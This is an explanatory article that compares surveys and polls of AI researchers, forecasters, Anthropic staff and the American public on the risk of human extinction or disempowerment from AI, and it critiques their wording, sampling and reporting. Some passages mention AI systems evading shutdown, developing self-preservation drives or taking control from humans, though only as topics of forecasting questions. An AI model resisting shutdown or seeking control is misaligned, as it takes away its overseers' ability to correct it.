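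The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" as an open-ended question, and 3,718 people answered. They sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 125 people.

That figure is low, but so are all the others on the list. Only 1.3% named environmental harm and 0.2% named international conflict. These results don't show that AI researchers think an arms race is harmless, because when people can give only one answer out of dozens, most of their worries go unrecorded.

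The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" is a separate category with 4.0%, "advanced AI" has 2.0% and "disempowerment" has 1.0%. One answer under "disempowerment" was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what Grace and colleagues asked about. The four categories add up to about 10%, or a bit less if some answers fell into more than one, which would put them almost level with malicious use at the top of the list. Not everyone in these categories had a catastrophe in mind, so the share of researchers whose main worry is losing control to AI is probably between 3% and 10%.

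### How both results can be true

Asking researchers how likely a risk is differs from asking which risk worries them most. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance that AI will end human control at some point, and be nearly certain that people are using it to spread lies this year. Asked for one worry, many such researchers would name the lies, because that harm is happening now and they can see who is responsible and what might help.

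The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues also described eleven troubling scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of manipulation of public opinion. Next came dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not among the top five. So when asked about concern instead of probability, researchers whose median estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% produced a ranking much like UCL's. For each of the eleven scenarios, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, which a survey that allows one answer per person could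 not have shown.

O’Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. This is consistent with the optimistic majority in the earlier survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but their data don't really support this. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind, but it seems unlikely that most were thinking of a normal technology like electricity. People who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), although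 very few of them did so.

### The dispute over leading questions

Several researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey when its results came out, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objected that some questions asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

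Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for the question on long-run effects, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, where anyone who thinks such machines will never exist can answer 0%. Van Erven's complaint applies to the basic version of the extinction question. The loss-of-control version names a cause and got higher estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have produced lower ones.

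A broader objection is that asking about extinction makes it seem like a serious possibility, which is probably true to some extent. UCL's blank box avoids this, but it can't measure a probability. Pollsters could learn more by varying the form of the question. Asking the public for odds instead of percentages, for instance, has produced far lower answers. Dietterich would rather fund careful analysis of each risk than collect guesses, and he is surely right that the analysis would be worth more. But governments will have to rely on guesses for the decisions they make before it is finished.

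Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied to her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025). About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so sceptics did not quit in disgust at the extinction questions, as some had suspected. Nor is it true that few people answered those questions. The groups for each version look small only because Grace split the respondents among the versions. Half of the respondents had considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw the word "extinction".

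Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, which include Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. Grace says that money for this sort of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anybody, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Funding is a good reason to examine a survey's methods closely, but it isn't evidence that they are flawed.

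The more serious question is who replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that other busy, senior people would do the same, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to reply as researchers in general. This doesn't matter much, because their answers were similar: 59% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field, 48% did. Mitchell also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which is a real gap in a survey about AI's effects on society.

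Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. Grace's best evidence against a large effect is that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. She mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents didn't reply because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high.

Suppose it is correct, that all of these people would have answered 0%, and that everyone else who didn't reply thinks like the people who did. The share of researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would then fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would still be 5%. The median would drop below 5% if about one in six of the people who didn't reply would have answered 0%, which is not far-fetched. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a large share of AI researchers take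 the risk seriously, but the exact median is less certain.

Grace is harsher about the UCL survey. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own, and says that the team chose its population in an opaque way, reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently discarded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5% of the people they invited finished it, and they analysed responses from 4%, which matches Grace's figure. In their 2026 paper, they answer some of her other points. They describe how they found authors to invite, explain that they kept only completed questionnaires from people who had agreed to a consent form, and acknowledge that some self-selection is likely. Grace's survey is still better at getting a representative set of researchers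 to reply, while UCL's is better at finding out what researchers bring up without prompting.

### What the headlines did to the median

Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI could wipe out humanity varied enormously, with a median of 5%. According to Scientific American, news headlines in January 2024 were all versions of the claim that researchers think there's a 5% chance. This wrongly implied that researchers agreed on the figure.

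They also left out permanent disempowerment, which the question covered along with extinction. Grace lists combining the two outcomes among the survey's real weaknesses. She says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of what respondents had in mind, and that "risk of extinction" can therefore be a misleading summary. The word "could" adds to the confusion, because respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause such an outcome, whereas nearly everyone would agree that there is some chance it could.

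Scientific American's article correctly reports that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, but its headline describes the survey as exaggerating the risk. A survey of opinion can exaggerate how worried people are, but it doesn't measure the risk itself.

The UCL result needs similar care. O'Donovan and colleagues write in their abstract that only 3% of researchers "prioritise existential risks", but they found only that 3% put these risks first. Anyone who put them second would have written down something else, so the survey would not have recorded that second choice.

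### Whether knowledge explains the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a survey to test whether researchers disagree so much because some of them haven't heard the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

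Respondents rated how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Most (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which leaves out those who knew a little about it.

People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field found that beliefs like these cluster around two views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control.

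Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. If so, researchers would become more worried as they learned more. But the causation could easily run the other way, because someone already worried about AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while someone who finds the subject silly won't bother. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in their much larger sample, where people who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. They say they can't tell which explanation is right.

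Field's own results count against the first reading. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The safety researchers alone could account for much of that correlation, because they disagreed strongly with the claim and knew the terms much better than anyone else.

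Field also asked respondents to read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed. One short text adds little knowledge, and only 87 people completed that part of the survey, so it could have missed a modest effect. But it was the only part of the study that could separate cause from effect, and it did not clearly support the first interpretation.

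Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This is much of what "instrumental convergence" means, and many of them must have reached that view without knowing the term. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that figure may well be too high for the field as a whole, because the response rate was about 10% and the questionnaire was about AI safety.

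Both readings are probably partly true. The arguments persuade some people who come across them, and people who find the conclusion plausible are more likely to look for the arguments. Nobody has yet measured how much each effect contributes. Until somebody does, it's unfair to dismiss the sceptics as ignorant, or the worried as people who only read arguments they already agreed with.

### The people who work on the risk

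The same problem affects any survey of specialists in AI safety. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among ordinary AI researchers two years earlier.

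Unlike the basic AI Impacts question, the organisers' question covered threats to humanity's survival from any cause, including nuclear war, and set a deadline of 2100. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that such a future might not be bad.

Differences in wording are unlikely to account for a fivefold gap. The attendees know the arguments far better than a typical author of a computer vision paper, but someone who had studied the same arguments and found them weak would probably not have been at the summit. The 25% figure therefore measures what committed specialists believe, not what a neutral person would believe after learning what they know.

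When the organisers asked where their community should put more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly toward spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over.

### Surveys since 2024

Both large surveys are out of date. Their respondents answered in October 2023 and the summer of 2024, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Opinions about what current methods can achieve have probably changed the most. In Field's survey, for example, only 27% thought existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI.

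Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner, but their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, so estimates of the risk don't simply rise as the technology gets closer.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when Grace said they would be out soon. The organisation has since announced a survey titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarised as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The summary suggests that researchers' expected dates have moved closer again and that they are still worried, but it does not include a new median.

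Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the basic version of the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' estimate was about twice the researchers' median. Language models learn from what people have written, including a good deal about this survey, so their answers are better evidence of the published debate than of the risk.

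*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing much changes. Even with practical countermeasures, they put five above 10%, including AI with dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5% from 2023, because the bar here is much lower. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

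In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on the newest survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The questions differ, and the respondents may too, so the two results don't establish a trend. But if the two groups are at all similar, support for slowing down has grown a good deal in three years.

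## Experts, forecasters and the public answering the same questions

Surveys of AI researchers and polls of the public use such different questions that it is hard to tell whether the two groups disagree. A few projects have put the same questions to both, and some have also included superforecasters. The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. The institute wrote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that little work had systematically mapped what computer scientists, economists and the public each believe about AI, or why. It surveys the panel monthly and plans to do so for three years.

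### Fifty deaths, or a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results of LEAP's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

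An AI incident that kills more than 50 people is a long way from an existential threat, since a single airliner crash can kill that many. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that such an incident, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. The typical expert gave a 62% chance of it happening at all, which implies a chance of about 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5).

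The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by the end of it. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The institute describes the rapid-progress figures as roughly five times higher, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure is more than twelve times higher. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% that AI researchers gave for extinction or disempowerment, because they exclude a future in which AI permanently takes control without killing many people.

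Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every other danger, while others treated those dangers as serious in their own right. Some of this disagreement is about how to classify the same event. If terrorists used a chatbot to help make a virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under biology.

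In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which came close to meeting the question's terms but didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. These forecasters take the danger seriously but don't think of AI as an unstoppable wave.

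### Whether the public is the more alarmed group

The experts' figure on this question was nearly twice the public's 35%, which does not fit the view that ordinary people are frightened of AI and experts are calm. One possible reason for the gap is that the public expects weaker AI and so has less reason to expect it to cause a disaster. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the previous round of LEAP in April and May 2026, reports when each group expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median year was 2037, seven years after the experts'.

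| LEAP question, 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |

Yet the public was also the group least likely to expect AI to benefit the country. People can be pessimistic about AI without expecting it to kill anyone. Two thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% thought it would make them worse at making difficult decisions. Experts were just as pessimistic about relationships (68%) but more hopeful about most other things.

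So the public is more pessimistic about life with AI but less pessimistic about this kind of accident. This partly supports Amodei's complaint that people don't see how close the tsunami is. But the public's 35% figure is for an event with as few as 50 deaths, so it is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is.

### What counts as slow progress

LEAP's scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it that way. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can review literature as well as a good PhD student, handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and book a family holiday, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. It can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of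 research in days or weeks. A moderate scenario lies between the two.

When the institute published its first results in November 2025, a critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that respondents had no slower option. One of the researchers replied that respondents were asked to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered slower futures. He added that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already come true. The objection is weaker now, because AI finds new solutions to difficult problems fairly often. Progress is moving beyond the slow scenario, to which the experts assigned 2%.

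Critics also objected to how the institute reported its scenario forecasts. It had asked panel members to predict what share of the panel, looking back in 2030, would pick each scenario. The average expert expected 23% to pick rapid progress and 28% to pick slow progress. The institute first reported these shares as the chance of each scenario, but a share is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think her chance of winning the election is 80%. A blogger known as titotal helped persuade the institute that this was an error, and it corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

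The mistake doesn't affect the ninth-round figures, because the institute told forecasters which scenario to assume in that round, but it does make those figures harder to combine into one. If the shares even so roughly match the experts' probabilities, and moderate progress carries a risk between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be between about 4% and 8%. This range is only a rough guide to what the panel believes, because it combines answers given almost a year apart.

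### The tournament of 2022

LEAP grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments.

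Rewarding people for accuracy is easy when a question will be settled in two years. It is harder when the question is about 2100, and impossible for a correct forecast of extinction, because no one would be left to receive the reward. For the long-run questions, the institute used **reciprocal scoring**, in which participants also predict the other forecasters' answers and earn more the closer they get. This is meant to encourage careful thought about the question itself, since that may be the best way to predict what careful people will answer. But the method also rewards knowing what such people conventionally say. The institute gave separate prizes for good written arguments.

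*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from July 2023, reports that the experts' median forecast for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6%, while the superforecasters' was 1%. For a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI. AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For extinction from AI by 2030, the AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters', though both numbers were tiny.

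People on each side disagreed with one another more than the medians suggest. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nobody has a track record on probabilities as small as the lowest estimates, because checking whether a forecaster's one-in-a-million predictions come true one time in a million would take millions of predictions.

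Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument barely changed either side's views. One superforecaster thought the debate had been spread too thinly over 59 questions and had stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He said many of his colleagues saw recent progress in AI as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained that some teammates had made very little effort.

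The experts were also an unusual group. Of the experts who signed up, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People already worried about extinction were probably more willing to spend months debating it.

The groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. A superforecaster could think extinction from AI very unlikely and still think too few people were working on it.

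### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, whom it picked because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The participants read, wrote and argued on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried expert worked 31.

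At the start of the debate, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate explained little of even that small change. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

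The institute then looked for **cruxes**, meaning questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could act on their own in the world, including evading attempts to shut them down. Almost everything the two sides disagreed about concerned the years after 2030, and the researchers calculated that the answer to this question could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

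The sceptics and the worried group were much closer on longer periods and broader harms. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a steep fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, the median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group. Many sceptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually and thought it might go badly, but they expected it to take longer. They also doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that lead to extinction, thought even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, and had more faith that society would respond in time.

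The disagreement rested on different ways of thinking about the future. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. Both starting points are defensible, and it is hard to say what evidence short of the outcome would settle the matter.

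The institute chose these people because they were worried, so the 20% does not represent the views of AI experts in general. The definition of catastrophe was also narrow. It required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which excluded a prosperous world in which AI had permanently taken control from humans.

### Which side has been more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

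Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had assigned the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

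The experts' success in forecasting AI progress is weak evidence that they are right about extinction. Progress on the four AI tests was closely related, so the four forecasts are more like one lucky or unlucky guess than four. The experts were also too optimistic about climate technology, by more than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect more change in general, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

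The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Readers therefore can't use accuracy on the three-year questions to decide whose forecasts about extinction to trust, at least until the next large batch of questions is settled in 2030.

Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI since then, though not because of anyone's arguments in 2022. LEAP asked its panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now also expect AI that outperforms most professionals slightly sooner than experts do (2047 against 2050,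 if it comes this century). They were more pessimistic than experts on the 50-death question. It is less clear whether their views on extinction have moved as far, because someone can expect powerful AI without expecting it to kill everyone.

Experts and superforecasters may still be too cautious in their forecasts. In spring 2026, the median expert and superforecaster expected the best AI model to manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success by the end of the year. One model had already reached three hours and six minutes before that survey round closed.

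### Percentages and odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute's researchers surveyed members of the public and were surprised by how much the form of one question affected the answers. People asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others had to answer in the form "1 in X" and were shown the odds of some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million.

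The first answer, 5 per cent, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. They correspond to averages of 400 million deaths and about 530 deaths.

Asking for percentages probably raises people's estimates. Most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because it looks small. Odds of one in several million are familiar from lotteries. But the institute changed the examples and the format together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A study could separate the two effects by pairing percentages with examples of rare events, and odds with examples of common ones such as a coin landing tails.

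The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 13,000 over the rest of this century, without counting the risks from nuclear weapons or AI. Most respondents probably had no number in mind until they filled in the form, and the public survey mostly measured the form's effect on their answers.

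Whether a question asks for odds or a percentage matters for experts too, because nearly all their published estimates are percentages. One of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, replied that experts were probably less affected, because most had already thought about the subject and formed a view, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

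The tournament's reading material could have had a similar effect. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had taken the published estimates of around 10% as the pessimists' view and had not wanted to look crazier than that. If he is right, the list lowered some answers as well as raising others. The institute has started work on how to forecast very small probabilities, and LEAP includes tests of how the format affects its answers.

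Someone who had spent years on the question would be unlikely to move from 5% to 1 in 15 million just because they were asked for odds instead of a percentage. But the gap between 3% and 0.38% is much smaller than the effect of that change on the public, so it would be unwise to conclude much from the gap until somebody has asked both groups for odds.

### Pew's experts and Anthropic's staff

Two other projects compared experts with the public without asking about extinction. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily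 life, compared with 15% of experts. The public figure had barely changed by June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 52%.

LEAP asked nearly the same question as Pew about the next twenty years. Its experts gave almost the same answer as Pew's (57.5% compared with 56%), but its public was far more hopeful (42% compared with 17%). Pew let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, or that they weren't sure, and about half of the public did. LEAP's members of the public had also agreed to fill in long surveys about AI, which most people would not do. Both surveys show a gap between experts and the public, but its size depends a good deal on how a pollster recruits "the public" and what answers it allows.

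Pew's two groups had similar views on regulation. Despite the experts' optimism, more than half of each group feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

Anthropic used its own staff as the experts in its comparison. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 of them with 10,980 American adults, whom the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what comes next. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

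Some of the difference comes from the method. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains that the adults came from an opt-in online panel and could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those people out of the percentages. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

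Inside knowledge and self-interest could both explain why Anthropic's staff are so optimistic about AI's progress. They also seem to expect it much sooner than outside experts do. LEAP's median expert does not expect AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every kind of desk work until 2050. That is a harder test than doing most of one person's job, but the difference in difficulty is unlikely to account for a twenty-year gap. Headlines about what "experts" expect by 2030 should identify which group of experts they mean.

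Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and the public may be starting to revise its view. When Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

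## What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In three polls taken within four months in 2026, 27%, 63% and 73% of Americans gave an alarming answer about AI and human extinction. The differences probably reflect the questions more than the respondents.

### From a quarter to three quarters

The lowest figure comes from the magazine The Argument, which polled registered voters before the summer. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

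The other polls date from September, when the heads of several leading AI companies had just called for slower development. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First poll for Politico in which 17% of adults called the danger "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

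Two more September polls covered control but not extinction. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

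| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
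| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned, 38% very |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults, probability panel | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

A question that uses the word "likely" is the hardest to agree with. Someone who agrees with the median AI researcher, and so gives extinction or permanent disempowerment a 5% chance, would have to say that extinction is unlikely. On Politico's scale, the same person could arguably call a 5% chance that everyone dies a moderate risk, or even a significant one. Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with. Quinnipiac asked about concern instead of probability, and about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, so people could say they were concerned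 about a remote threat, or about one that humanity would probably overcome.

The same view can place a person in one poll's reported percentage but not another's. Ruth, the hypothetical nurse who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, would not be among The Argument's 27%, but she would probably be among Politico's 63% and certainly among Quinnipiac's 73%.

The top two answers in the Politico poll add up to 37%, which isn't far from The Argument's 27%. The ten-point difference could come from the wording, the samples (all adults in one poll, registered voters in the other) or a real increase in fear over the summer, and the two polls aren't enough to tell which.

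*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the people who chose "almost certain" as fatalistic. Some of them surely are, but others may be certain only that AI *could* destroy humanity. Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none, so confident sceptics were outnumbered but not rare. "Terrified" is his word, and the results he reports do not measure terror.

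The public gives far higher probabilities when asked for percentages than when asked for odds. These questions avoid that problem, but they leave each respondent to decide what "likely" or "moderate" means.

### What earlier polls show about wording

In April 2023, when pollsters had only just begun to ask about extinction from AI, YouGov polled 1,000 citizens on the subject. It found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 44% thought this at least somewhat likely. YouGov asked the same about eight other possible causes. AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion concerned 25%, and 25% also thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

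The question about aliens helps check the other numbers. Some people will call almost any catastrophe likely, perhaps because they are anxious or not paying much attention, and one in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes. AI scored much higher than aliens, so its 44% was not just noise. The 27% figure for "likely" in a poll on AI alone is weaker evidence, because that poll gives no comparison with other threats, such as an asteroid.

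Naming a cause also raises concern. Before YouGov mentioned any particular danger, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about one cause of extinction should be concerned about extinction. AI researchers made a similar error about loss of control.

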